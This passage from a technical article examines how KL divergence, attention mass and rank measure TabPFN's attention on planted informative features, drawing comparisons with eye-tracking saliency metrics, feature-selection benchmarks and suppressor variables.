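$$D(a\,\|\,t) = \underbrace{M\ln\frac{M}{T} + (1-M)\ln\frac{1-M}{1-T}}_{\text{leak to noise}} + \underbrace{M\,[\ln k - H(b)]}_{\text{informative unevenness}} + \underbrace{(1-M)\,[\ln(n-k) - H(c)]}_{\text{noise unevenness}}$$

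The table shows this calculation for five attention distributions, with a floor weight of 10⁻⁶. The lopsided distribution is the earlier example in which one informative feature gets 0.85 and the other gets 0.04, while one noise feature gets 0.06 and the other five get 0.01 each.

| Attention distribution | Leak | Informative unevenness | Noise unevenness | KL from target | KL from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
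| n = 8, informative features get 0.45 each | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| n = 8, lopsided | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 1.47 | 1.41 |
| n = 8, one informative feature gets everything | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| n = 8, two noise features get 0.45 each | 11.48 | 0 | 0.77 | 12.25 | 0.95 |
| n = 512, informative features get 0.048 each | 6.54 | 0 | 0 | 6.54 | 0.22 |

KL from target easily detects attention on the wrong pair, which KL from uniform does not. But it gives a better (lower) score to a model that ignores one informative feature completely (0.69) than to one that attends equally to both and puts 10% of its attention on noise (0.88). Someone who wants to know whether a model uses both features would rank the second model higher.

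Entropy can't be negative, so informative unevenness is at most *M* ln *k*, which is never more than 0.69 for two features. To explain why KL from target rose as they added random columns, Hu and Ghelichi suggest that TabPFN may favour one informative feature over the other, and that some random features may get more than the floor weight. Favouring one feature can add at most 0.69, however wide the table is, so any KL from target above 0.69 must involve attention on noise.

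Both references give equal weights within each group, so the two unevenness parts are the same in KL from uniform and KL from target. They cancel when one measure is subtracted from the other, and the difference depends only on the mass. Solving for the mass gives

$$M = \frac{-\ln(nw) - [D(a\,\|\,t) - D(a\,\|\,u)]}{\ln\big(T/(kw)\big)}$$

For 512 features, the difference is 6.54 − 0.22 = 6.32, and the formula gives (7.58 − 6.32)/13.12, or 0.096, as expected. Readers can use the formula to check published figures if the study calculated all of them from the same averaged distribution. Because the formula links the mass to the two KL divergences, a study that reports all three has reported only two independent numbers.

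### The floor weight changes the scale

The floor weight is arbitrary and independent of the model, but each tenfold reduction in it adds about (1 − *M*) ln 10 to KL from target. The next table shows the effect of varying the floor weight with the attention distributions of the running example fixed.

| Floor weight | KL from target, n = 8 | KL from target, n = 512 | Largest possible value | Value at n = 512 as a share of the largest |
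|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.42 | 2.38 | 9.21 | 26% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.88 | 6.54 | 13.82 | 47% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.57 | 12.79 | 20.72 | 62% |

The same attention over 512 features scores from 2.4 to 12.8, depending on the floor weight. The floor weight can also change which of two models scores better. A model that puts all its attention on one informative feature scores 0.69 with any of these floor weights. The eight-column model with 0.45 on each informative feature scores better than that model when the floor weight is 10⁻⁴ and worse when it is 10⁻⁶.

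Most attention heads also can't reach a score of zero. With a floor weight of 10⁻⁶, a zero score requires a logit gap of ln(0.5/10⁻⁶), or 13.1. In the Gemma 2B heads that Veličković and colleagues measured, the average gap between the highest and lowest logits was 5.69. A KL from target well above zero is therefore unsurprising, and the value means little unless the study states its floor weight and the number of features.

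### What eye-tracking researchers found

The same problem has long affected research on saliency models, which predict how people's gaze spreads over an image and are compared with eye-tracking data. Researchers usually put the human gaze distribution first and the prediction second, and add a small constant to the prediction to avoid dividing by zero. The largest penalties therefore come from places where people looked but the model predicted almost no gaze. In KL from target, where attention comes first, they come from noise features that get attention.

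Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compared eight measures on 300 images, each viewed by 39 people. One viewer's gaze map, used to predict where the other viewers looked, scored a KL divergence of 6.19, much worse than the 2.09 for a uniform map that ignores the image. By AUC, the same viewer's map was far better, at 0.80 against 0.50. A single person looks at only a few places in two seconds, so the map is close to zero in many places where others looked, and KL divergence penalizes those near-zero values heavily.

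Bylinskii and colleagues then set a random quarter of the salient pixels in the correct gaze maps to zero. AUC fell only from 0.92 to 0.85, but KL divergence rose from 0 to 2.55, worse than the uniform map. With three quarters of those pixels removed, KL divergence reached 8.18. They found that KL divergence and a closely related measure ranked saliency models very differently from most other measures, and traced this to the two measures' sensitivity to near-zero predictions. A larger constant or smoother predictions can reduce the disagreement.

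Work on drivers' gaze shows the effect of the constant most clearly. *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2023) used three common constants and three pieces of software to calculate the KL divergence between one recorded gaze map and one predicted map.

| Constant | Two standard implementations | The driving dataset's own code |
|---|---|---|
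| 10⁻⁴ | 3.53 | −2.71 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.14 | 2.32 |
| 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9.89 | 7.28 |

The two standard implementations agreed, and their scores nearly tripled between the largest constant and the smallest. The rise from 5.14 to 9.89 is about what would be expected if a quarter of the recorded gaze fell where the model predicted almost zero. The dataset's own code gave a negative value, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. It also gave −2.77 for two identical images, where the answer should be 0.

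Kotseruba and Tsotsos rescored three published models with one of the standard implementations and a smaller constant. The models kept their order, but the differences between them changed. The scores of the best two went from 1.56 and 1.59, almost a tie, to 2.33 and 2.63.

There is still no standard constant. *Learning Human Visual Attention on 3D Surfaces through Geometry-Queried Semantic Priors* (2026), for example, uses 10⁻⁸. KL divergence also still ranks models differently from other measures. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) asked several AI models to predict where ten people would look in 33 scenes. Gemini Pro was best on three measures, while GPT-4o was best on KL divergence.

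Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014), in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, found two different calculations under the name "KL divergence" in 18 papers. Six papers compared the predicted map with the map of human gaze, eleven compared a histogram of the model's saliency values at places where people looked with a histogram of its values at places where they didn't, and one did both. Inverting the model's map, so that its highest values become its lowest, mirrors both histograms and leaves their divergence unchanged, so a model that predicts exactly the opposite of human gaze can score as well as a good one. Similarly, KL from uniform doesn't distinguish attention on informative features from attention on noise.

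### Forward and reverse KL

Researchers call D(reference‖model) the forward KL and D(model‖reference) the reverse KL. Both of Hu and Ghelichi's measures are reverse KL, while the eye-tracking studies use forward KL.

Forward KL from a target needs no floor weight, because noise features with a target weight of exactly zero drop out of the sum and softmax keeps the attention weights in the denominator above zero. If attention is equal across the informative features, forward KL is −ln *M*, which in the running example is 0.11 with eight features and 2.35 with 512.

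Forward KL is better at detecting a neglected informative feature, while reverse KL reacts more strongly to attention on noise. Forward KL rises from 0.11 for the even eight-column distribution to 1.00 for the lopsided one, because one informative feature gets only 0.04 of the attention. Reverse KL rises only from 0.88 to 1.47. If the model ignores one informative feature entirely, forward KL is infinite and reverse KL is 0.69.

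Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, tried both directions of KL divergence as part of training. Their models take a CT scan as a stack of slices and learn from a single label for the whole scan, such as whether there is bleeding in the brain. Ideally, the highest attention weights fall on the slices that show the problem.

Diseased slices tend to be next to each other, so Harvey and colleagues added a penalty that pushes attention towards a bell curve. At each training step, they calculate the mean and variance of the slice position under the current attention weights, then penalise the divergence between the weights and a bell curve with the same mean and variance. With forward KL, the penalty is greatest where the curve is high and attention is low, which encourages attention to cover the whole curve. Reverse KL discourages attention outside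 the curve, because the penalty is greatest where attention is high and the curve is low.

For brain scans, the measure of localisation was AUC, which here is the chance that a diseased slice gets more attention than a healthy one from the same scan.

| Penalty | Localisation AUC | Whole-scan classification AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.736 | 0.919 |
| Squared error | 0.834 | 0.924 |
| Forward KL | 0.871 | 0.925 |
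| Reverse KL | 0.869 | 0.919 |

The direction of the KL divergence made almost no difference to localisation, and the gap of 0.002 is within the variation between repeated runs. One likely reason is that the bell curve follows the model's own attention, so the two rarely differ as sharply as an attention distribution and a target with tiny floor weights do.

The penalty improved localisation a lot but barely changed how well the model classified scans. Harvey and colleagues caution that better agreement with the experts' labels doesn't by itself mean that the attended slices caused the prediction. A fixed bell curve centred on the middle slice, which ignores the image, reached a localisation AUC of 0.850. Attention can therefore match the annotations well just because diseased slices are often near the middle.

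Harvey and colleagues also describe a version for when the slice labels are known, in which the reference spreads its weight evenly over the diseased slices and gives the others zero. This is the planted-feature target without a floor weight, so only forward KL would be finite. A model trained this way would score well on KL from target, so the score would mostly show that the training had worked.

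### Ways to make the numbers comparable

The simplest remedy is to divide by the ceiling. For KL from uniform, this gives a value between 0 and 1, but a perfect even split between two informative features gets only 0.67 with eight columns and 0.89 with 512. Dividing also doesn't help KL from uniform tell informative features from noise. For KL from target, the ceiling is ln(1/*w*), reached when one noise feature gets all the attention. Dividing by it doesn't remove the effect of the floor weight, since the shares in the floor-weight table still differ (26%, 47% and 62%).

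Jensen–Shannon divergence needs no floor weight. It averages the attention distribution and the target, then takes the mean of their KL divergences from that average. The average is above zero wherever either distribution is, so the result is always finite. The divergence is the same in both directions and, as *EgoCampus* (2025) notes in a study of pedestrians' gaze, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that don't overlap (with base-2 logarithms). It still combines different failures in one number. The lopsided distribution scores 0.26, and so does an even one with an attention mass of only 0.57.

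Kümmerer and colleagues recommend information gain, which measures how much better a model predicts human gaze than a baseline does, in bits per fixation. A version for planted features averages log₂(*n a*_j) over the informative features. It is zero for uniform attention and at most log₂(*n*/*k*), and it needs no floor weight. It is forward KL on a different scale, so it falls sharply when the model gives an informative feature very little attention.

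The last option is to report the three parts separately, with the mass in place of the leak. The unevenness within each group is ln *k* − *H*(*b*) for informative features and ln(*n* − *k*) − *H*(*c*) for noise features, not multiplied by *M* or 1 − *M*. None of these numbers depends on a floor weight.

| Measure | n = 8, even | n = 8, lopsided | n = 512, even |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from uniform, share of ceiling | 46% | 68% | 3.5% |
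| Jensen–Shannon divergence from target | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Information gain, share of maximum | 92% | 28% | 58% |
| Attention mass | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.096 |
| Informative unevenness (maximum 0.69) | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Noise unevenness | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

The single-number measures rank different distributions as worst. Jensen–Shannon divergence ranks the wide table last because most of its attention is on noise, while information gain ranks the lopsided distribution last because an informative feature gets too little attention. The separate parts show both problems, and readers can use them to calculate KL from uniform or KL from target with any floor weight.

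## Controlled experiments: planting two informative features in a table

Hu and Ghelichi calculated mass, ratio, rank and KL divergence for one model, TabPFN v2, as they widened its input tables, added rows and flipped labels. How TabPFN reads a table determines what these metrics can measure.

### A model trained on synthetic tables

Analysts normally train a new model for every table, but TabPFN was trained once, on millions of synthetic tables, and its parameters stay fixed afterwards. The synthetic tables were generated from random causal graphs, in which some variables determine others, and included missing values, outliers and uninformative columns. During training, the network received labelled rows from a table and predicted the labels of other rows in the same table. Each table had its own rule for the labels, so memorising one rule didn't help with the next table, and training favoured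 a general procedure for working out a rule from examples.

To classify new loan applicants, a bank would give TabPFN its records of past borrowers and new applicants together, and the network would predict the missing labels in one pass. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026), every cell becomes a token, and each row has one more token for its label, which is a placeholder if the label is unknown. The network also adds a perturbation to each feature's tokens to distinguish the columns.

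The network then alternates between two kinds of attention. In feature attention, a token collects information from the other tokens in its row, so the network can combine an applicant's income with their age. In row attention, a token collects information from the same column in other rows. After the last layer, the network converts the placeholder's vector into a score for each of up to ten classes.

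Hu and Ghelichi measured only feature attention. The known labels are all in other rows, so they can reach a new applicant's row only through row attention. Even a perfect attention mass would therefore not measure how TabPFN uses the labelled examples.

### The baseline table

The baseline table had 1,500 labelled rows, two informative features and six random ones. A generator in the Python library scikit-learn produced the data. The generator draws each class's informative features from a normal distribution, fills the other columns with numbers unrelated to the class and reassigns 1% of the labels at random. TabPFN reached an AUC of 0.974 on a 1,500-row test set.

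Hu and Ghelichi averaged the attention weights over rows and heads and plotted four of the twelve layers. At layer 3, the label token receives most of the attention. In layers 6 and 9, attention spreads across the features and then starts to settle on the informative pair, and by layer 12 it is concentrated there. The tokens' vectors change along with the attention. In a two-dimensional projection, informative and random features are mixed at layer 3 and clearly separated at layer 12.

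However, layer 12 may be too late to explain the prediction. In simple arithmetic tasks, Gupta and colleagues could already read both the inputs and the answer from the placeholder's vector at layer 5.

Hu and Ghelichi also compared attention with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the feature values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of repayment on average, 80% given only income, 60% given only age and 95% given both. Income adds 30 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 32.5. Age adds 10 or 15, so its value is 12.5, and the two values add up to the full 45-point rise.

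In the baseline table, the two informative features, 0 and 1, had by far the largest SHAP values, and feature 0 ranked above feature 1 on both SHAP and attention. A random ranking would match the top two features in the right order once in 56 tries, so the agreement is probably not luck. But the six random features had almost no importance to rank, so the comparison can't show whether attention tracks smaller differences. SHAP is also better evidence than attention that the predictions depend on the informative features, because it is computed by changing the inputs and observing the output.

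### From 4 to 512 columns

In the width test, Hu and Ghelichi kept two informative features and added random columns to raise the total number of features from 4 to 512. AUC stayed high, and the informative features were always the two most attended. KL from uniform never fell below 0.2, while KL from target rose. They conclude that attention stays sharp and that TabPFN doesn't shift substantial attention to the random columns.

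They also report exact attention ratios at layer 12 for three further sets of tables, which make it possible to check these conclusions. One set uses a different random seed, another gives each class two clouds of points instead of one, and the last moves the classes closer together. The attention mass follows from the ratio *R*:

$$M = \frac{kR}{kR + n - k}$$

The table shows the results for the different seed. The AUCs and ratios come from Hu and Ghelichi, and the other columns are calculated from the ratios. The KL values are minimums because they were computed as if attention were equal within each group of features.

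| Features (n) | AUC | Attention ratio | Attention mass | KL from uniform | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.995 | 48 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.992 | 42 | 0.86 | 1.39 | 1.19 |
| 32 | 0.996 | 159 | 0.91 | 2.25 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.990 | 179 | 0.85 | 2.54 | 1.01 |
| 128 | 0.996 | 264 | 0.81 | 2.87 | 1.24 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 228 | 0.64 | 2.47 | 2.31 |
| 512 | 0.997 | 168 | 0.40 | 1.53 | 3.90 |

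The claim about random columns does not hold here, because their share of the attention rises from 6% to 60%. In the other two sets it reaches 64% and 67%. The weights always add up to 1, so the random columns gain whatever the informative pair loses, even if the pair's share falls because of a growing denominator, as Hu and Ghelichi say.

The ratio and rank results hold up much better than attention mass as columns are added. Each informative feature gets 48 times as much attention as the average random column at 8 columns, and 168 times as much at 512. If the ratio had stayed at 48, the mass would have dropped to 0.16 instead of 0.40, so TabPFN's higher ratio offset part of the dilution. In the main tables, the informative pair also ranks on top at 512 columns, which would be very unlikely by chance.

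KL from uniform is higher at 512 columns than at 8, although attention mass has more than halved. The minimum of 0.2 in the main tables can't be at eight columns, because Hu and Ghelichi report values above 1 for tables of that width. It is probably at four, where even splitting all attention evenly between the two informative features gives only ln(4/2), or 0.69. The ratios, not the 0.2 threshold, show that attention in the wide tables was still far from uniform.

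Nearly all of the rise in KL from target comes from attention on random columns. At 512 columns, an uneven split between the informative features could add at most *M* ln 2, or 0.28, to the 3.90 in the table.

An uneven split isn't necessarily a fault, either. With two informative features and one cluster per class, scikit-learn centres the two classes on randomly chosen corners of a square. If the corners are adjacent, the centres differ on only one feature, and a good model might reasonably attend to that feature more.

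The attention mass on the two informative features fell from 0.94 to 0.40, so most of TabPFN's layer-12 attention went to random numbers. The AUC went from 0.995 to 0.997, which shows that a low attention mass did not mean poor predictions here. This may be because the value vectors of the random columns are short or cancel out, or because the label token had already received the relevant information in earlier layers.

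Small differences between widths mean little. Hu and Ghelichi give one value per setting, without intervals or repeated runs, and the ratio jumps from 42 at 16 columns to 159 at 32. The order of magnitude is more trustworthy, since all 21 ratios across the three sets are between 42 and 317.

### More rows

For the row test, Hu and Ghelichi kept eight columns and increased the number of training rows from 1,500 to 12,000. The informative features still ranked highest, and the KL divergence from uniform stayed above 1. In the three further sets, the ratios ranged from 35 to 134, which corresponds to an attention mass of 0.92 to 0.98.

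Hu and Ghelichi conclude that adding data doesn't weaken the model's focus on informative features. There was little reason to expect that it would, because feature attention is divided among the eight features within a row, however many rows there are. Extra rows do share row attention, but the study didn't measure that.

Predictive performance also fluctuated as the number of rows increased. For the tables with closer classes, the AUCs from 3,000 to 12,000 rows were 0.978, 0.995, 0.928, 0.991, 0.926, 0.873 and 0.968. In the width test on the same kind of data, AUC stayed between 0.874 and 0.890.

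The generator probably caused these swings. It draws all of its random numbers from one sequence, so asking for more rows also changes the shape of the classes, and some shapes make the classes easier to tell apart. If so, the test varied both the number of rows and the shape of the classes. The different seed also gives the same ratio, 48.727, at both 6,000 and 9,000 rows, which may be a copying error.

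### Wrong labels

Hu and Ghelichi then flipped up to 35% of the labels in tables with 6,000 rows, two informative features and 14 random ones. AUC barely changed, and for the different seed it was 0.999 at every noise level from 5% to 35%.

An AUC that high is possible only if the test labels were clean. If 35% of them were wrong, even a model that always predicted the true label would score only about 0.65. The test therefore measures whether TabPFN can learn the correct rule from examples when some of their labels are wrong.

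Random flips make this easier than it sounds. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that a row with features *x* truly belongs to class 1, and ρ the fraction of labels flipped. The chance that its recorded label is 1 is then

$$\tilde p(x) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,p(x)$$

With ρ = 0.35, this is 0.35 + 0.30 *p*(*x*). It still rises with *p*(*x*), so the rows keep the same order from least to most likely to belong to class 1, and AUC depends only on that order. But the flips shrink the differences in probability between rows to 30% of their original size. Near the boundary between the classes, a model needs roughly 1/0.30², or 11, times as many rows to estimate those differences equally well. By that rule, 6,000 noisy rows are about as informative as 540 clean ones, which is still plenty for two features.

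Real labelling errors often depend on the features. If a clinic misses a disease mainly in older patients, for example, its errors depend on age and can change the order.

Label noise may have affected attention slightly. In the tables with closer classes, the ratio fell from 110 at 5% noise to 57 at 35%, while AUC fell only from 0.931 to 0.924. In the tables with two clouds per class, the ratio varied without a clear trend.

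Hu and Ghelichi also noticed that feature 0 got less attention at layer 12 when 35% of the labels were wrong. They suggest that its stronger predictive power may have led to mislabelling, but they flipped the labels at random, so no feature could have caused the errors. Feature 0 might have predicted the recorded labels less reliably, or the difference might be due to chance.

### Earlier tests that ranked planted features

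Researchers planted features long before they measured attention in TabPFN. The scikit-learn generator follows an algorithm from a 2003 competition on feature selection.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced L2X in *Learning to Explain*. L2X is a network that picks the *k* features that best explain another model's output for each row. They tested it on four kinds of data with planted informative features. In one, the label depends on the product of two features, and neither is informative alone. In another, feature 1 controls whether the label depends on features 2–5 or features 6–9.

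Chen and colleagues calculated the median rank of the true features for each of 10,000 rows. L2X did best on the switching data and one other dataset, and tied with SHAP and another method on the product data. Every method was close to perfect on the remaining dataset.

The median rank can be perfect even when the model completely misses a true feature. If four true features rank 0, 1, 2 and 9 (counting from 0), their median rank is 1.5, the same as for a perfect 0, 1, 2 and 3. The mean rank would rise from 1.5 to 3.

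Averaging attention over rows would also be misleading on the switching data, because the average would spread over all nine features even if the model attended only to the right ones in every row. Hu and Ghelichi's tables avoid this problem because the same two features are informative in every row.

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) chooses how many features to select for each row instead of fixing *k* in advance. Testing it requires both the true positive rate, which is the share of relevant features that the method selects, and the false discovery rate, which is the share of selected features that are irrelevant. When a method selects exactly *k* features and *k* are relevant, the true positive rate equals the top-k share and the two rates add up to 1. When the number selected can vary, either rate can be good while the other is poor.

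The INVASE tests use six datasets with 11 features each. According to *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023), the same features matter in every row of the first three datasets, while the number of relevant features varies between rows in the others. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) reports a true positive rate of 100% and a false discovery rate of 0% for INVASE on the first three. Its rerun on the sixth dataset gave rates of 90.1% and 7.4%.

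To calculate true positive and false discovery rates from attention weights, an analyst has to choose a cutoff. In the lopsided eight-column example, the informative features get 0.85 and 0.04 of the attention and one noise feature gets 0.06. Selecting every feature above the even share of 0.125 gives a true positive rate of 50% and a false discovery rate of 0%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.03 raises the rates to 100% and 33%.

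Good scores on planted data can also depend on the amount of training data. L2X used a million training samples in its original tests, but it often performed poorly when *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) limited it to 1,000.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a deeper problem with both methods. L2X and INVASE train a selector, which picks features, together with a predictor, which sees only the selected features. The selector can therefore predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of features. When Jethani and colleagues had L2X select a single pixel from images of handwritten digits, the predictor identified the digit with 96% accuracy. This is possible because the selector can use the pixel's position as a code for the digit, which the pixel's brightness alone couldn't identify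 so accurately.

They also proved that this kind of training favours leaving out switch features. In the switching data, the selector can read feature 1 and select the group of features that applies. The predictor can already infer which rule to use from the selected group, so selecting feature 1 as well would add nothing. The explanation then omits a feature that matters in every row. This omission lowers the true positive rate, which can be measured because the true features of planted data are known.

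Škrlj, Džeroski and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks*, tested attention on planted features. They generated 1,000 rows with 100 features, 50 of them relevant, and trained a small attention network. Features assessed as important got more attention in positive-class rows than in negative-class rows. This doesn't show that relevant features got more attention than irrelevant ones. Showing that would require plotting both groups. Because half of the features were relevant, spreading attention evenly would already give them an attention mass of 0.5.

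### How demanding a planted table is

When experimenters plant two informative features in a table, they know which columns are informative and what score to expect by chance, and they can repeat the experiment as often as needed. They can also change one property while keeping the others fixed, provided that the generator can vary them independently. But the results depend on how easily a random column can be mistaken for an informative one.

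Hu and Ghelichi's width test makes it fairly easy to tell informative features from random ones. With 1,500 rows and 510 random columns, the strongest correlation between a random column and the label is typically only about 0.08, so even a simple comparison of correlations would often find the informative features. With 50 rows and 5,000 random columns, the strongest correlation is about 0.5, so a random column can look very useful.

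Kolberg and colleagues tested their extended version of TabPFN v2 under similar conditions. They used the same scikit-learn generator to create tables with 50 rows and 200 to 5,000 features, of which three, five or seven were informative. They repeated each setting with five random seeds and compared the attention ranking with feature importances from a random forest, a collection of decision trees. The top-k share was about as high for attention as for the forest.

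This is a harder test of ranking, and the forest provides a comparison that Hu and Ghelichi's study lacks. Without one, stable performance could mean either that the model is robust or that the table is easy. However, the model tested here had additional training on wide tables, so the result may not hold for TabPFN v2.

Column order needs a control too. Hu and Ghelichi always put the informative features first and turned off TabPFN's column shuffling. They argue that TabPFN treats columns as an unordered set, but it perturbs each column differently, so it could favor certain positions. Moving the informative pair to other columns would be an easy way to check.

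TabPFN's training tables also contained uninformative columns. Hu and Ghelichi suggest that this may explain why the model attends so little to the random columns, but note that testing this would require training comparable models on different synthetic data. Unhelpful columns in real tables are rarely pure noise. They may duplicate a useful column, contain errors or predict the label only at one hospital. Hu and Ghelichi also tested correlated features, which competed with the informative pair for attention.

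The attention measures in these tests don't show that the predictions depend on the planted features. In the width and row tests, high accuracy does imply that TabPFN uses at least one of the informative features, because no other feature contains information about the label. But it doesn't show whether TabPFN uses both, or whether the attention weights reflect how much it uses each.

Hu and Ghelichi leave tests on real tables, and on tables that are both long and wide, to future work. TabPFN normally uses a faster form of attention that never stores the full weight matrices. Extracting the weights requires storing them, which takes so much memory that the tests could not reach the model's upper limits on rows and columns at the same time.

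## When the list of informative features is wrong

Attention mass, attention ratio, rank, top-k share and KL from target all depend on a list of features that should matter. Only KL from uniform needs no list. If the list omits a feature that a good model needs, or includes one it doesn't need, a model that works well can get a bad score.

The list of informative features was reliable in Hu and Ghelichi's tables of random columns, because those columns could not help any model. Hu and Ghelichi also built tables in which some columns outside the list were useful.

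### Columns that carry the same signal

These tables had 512 columns, two of them informative. Between 1 and 128 of the other columns were nonlinear transformations of those two. Each was the square, sine or exponential of one informative feature, or the product of both. Hu and Ghelichi then rescaled and shifted each transformed column by random amounts.

AUC stayed high, but attention moved away from the original pair. The next table shows the pair's attention mass at layer 12, calculated from the published attention ratios for the three additional sets of tables. The row for zero comes from the width test.

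| Correlated features | Different seed | Two clouds per class | Closer classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 128 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Within each set, AUC varied by no more than 0.003. In the main tables, the two original features were sometimes no longer the two most attended.

Hu and Ghelichi added a wider target to find out where the attention went. This target gives equal weights to the informative and correlated features and a tiny weight to the rest. With many correlated features, KL from the wider target (KL3 in their study) was smaller than KL from either the original target or the uniform distribution.

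That it was smaller than KL from the original target means little, because a longer list is easier to match. With a floor weight of 10⁻⁶, even uniform attention over 512 columns scores 7.5 against a target of 2 features and 5.3 against a target of 130. The comparison with KL from uniform is more informative. By the formula that links the two divergences to the mass, KL from a target of *k* features is the smaller one only if

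$$M > \frac{-\ln(nw)}{\ln\big(T/(kw)\big)}$$

where *M* is now the mass on all *k* features. For 130 features out of 512, the threshold is 0.85. So with 128 correlated features, the informative and correlated columns together must have received at least 85% of the attention, although they made up only a quarter of the table. Most of the attention that the original pair lost went to its transformations and not to random columns.

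The eight-column example shows that this isn't an error. Suppose exact copies of the two informative features replace two of the six noise features, and the logit gap stays at 3.30.

| Measure | Without copies | With two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on the original pair | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Mass on the pair and its copies | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Mass on noise | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| KL from the original target | 0.88 | 5.95 |
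| KL from the wider target | – | 0.29 |

The head now gives less attention to noise, but every measure that uses the original list gets worse. A copy has the same key and value vectors as its original, so the head collects the same information from either.

Hu and Ghelichi's SHAP results suggest that TabPFN's predictions also depended on the transformed columns. With eight correlated features, feature 0 still had the largest SHAP value, but feature 1 dropped out of the top two. Hu and Ghelichi describe the correlated features as possible "alternate routes" to the same signal, and warn that such features make it harder to tell which variables explain the label.

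The exponential of a feature predicts the label about as well as the original because it keeps the rows in the same order, apart from extreme values, which Hu and Ghelichi capped. The square can be a worse substitute because it loses the sign. If one class is centred at 1 and the other at −1 with equal spread, the squared feature has the same distribution in both classes, so it can't predict the label on its own. Some squares may still help because the generator stretches each class differently, but the wider list probably includes some columns that a good model would ignore.

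### Features that help without predicting anything

A feature can be unrelated to the label and still be necessary. Let *s* be a signal and *d* a disturbance that is independent of it, and suppose a table contains

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = s$$

The column *x*₂ is independent of *y*, so it can't predict the label on its own. But *x*₁ − *x*₂ equals *y* exactly. If *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability and *x*₂ is a standard normal draw, the best model using only *x*₁ is right 84% of the time, a model using only *x*₂ is right 50% of the time, and the best model using both is always right. For instance, when *x*₁ = 0.5, the label is 1 if *x*₂ = −0.5 and −1 if *x*₂ = 1.5.

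Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high.

Suppose the analyst lists only *x*₁ as informative. One model gives 0.45 of its attention to each of *x*₁ and *x*₂ and is always right. Another gives 0.90 to *x*₁ and none to *x*₂, and is right 84% of the time. The second model has the higher attention mass, 0.90 against 0.45, even though it is less accurate.

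Suppressors don't have to be exact copies of the disturbance. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general case, in which the noise in the two columns has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation *c*. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) The best linear model then weights the columns in the ratio

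$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

With *c* = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's weight has the same magnitude as the informative feature's but the opposite sign. In other cases, its magnitude is more than twice as large.

Wilming and Haufe's group instead proposes that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, which makes any credit for *x*₂ a false positive. The group is concerned about how people read explanations. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A clinician who sees that a model relies on sex may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

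Both lists are defensible because they serve different purposes. Wilming and colleagues themselves distinguish the features associated with the target (here only *x*₁) from those that influence the model (here both). The first list is useful for finding possible causes or correlates of a disease, but checking whether a model attends to the features it needs requires the second.

In their experiment, they generated 8 × 8 images with a signal in the two left corners and a disturbance in the two upper corners, so the upper right corner contained no information about the class. They trained linear classifiers and scored several explanation methods by how well they separated signal pixels from the rest. Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, had a median AUC of only about 0.6. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and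 measures the loss in accuracy, did no better. In a sample dataset, it rated the upper right corner as far more important than the lower left, where the signal was free of the disturbance. This rating was probably partly correct, because the classifier could use the upper right corner to clean up the signal in the upper left.

Whether a model "uses" a suppressor is also ambiguous. Haufe and colleagues point out that if the disturbance itself changes, both columns change and the prediction stays the same. But the prediction does change if an experimenter edits only the *x*₂ column.

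A high score for an unlisted feature doesn't prove that it is a suppressor, though. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a watermark mostly on dogs, with a watermark on half of each class, or with no watermark. The first kind of network relied on the watermark, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. But five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds, including networks that had never seen one in training. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to its area, while whether it had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%.

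Clark and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods they tested respond mainly to visually striking structures. They did not test attention weights, but the same check would be useful there. If a planted feature is also the most striking part of the input, its high score may have little to do with whether it is informative.

### Interactions, missing context and unneeded evidence

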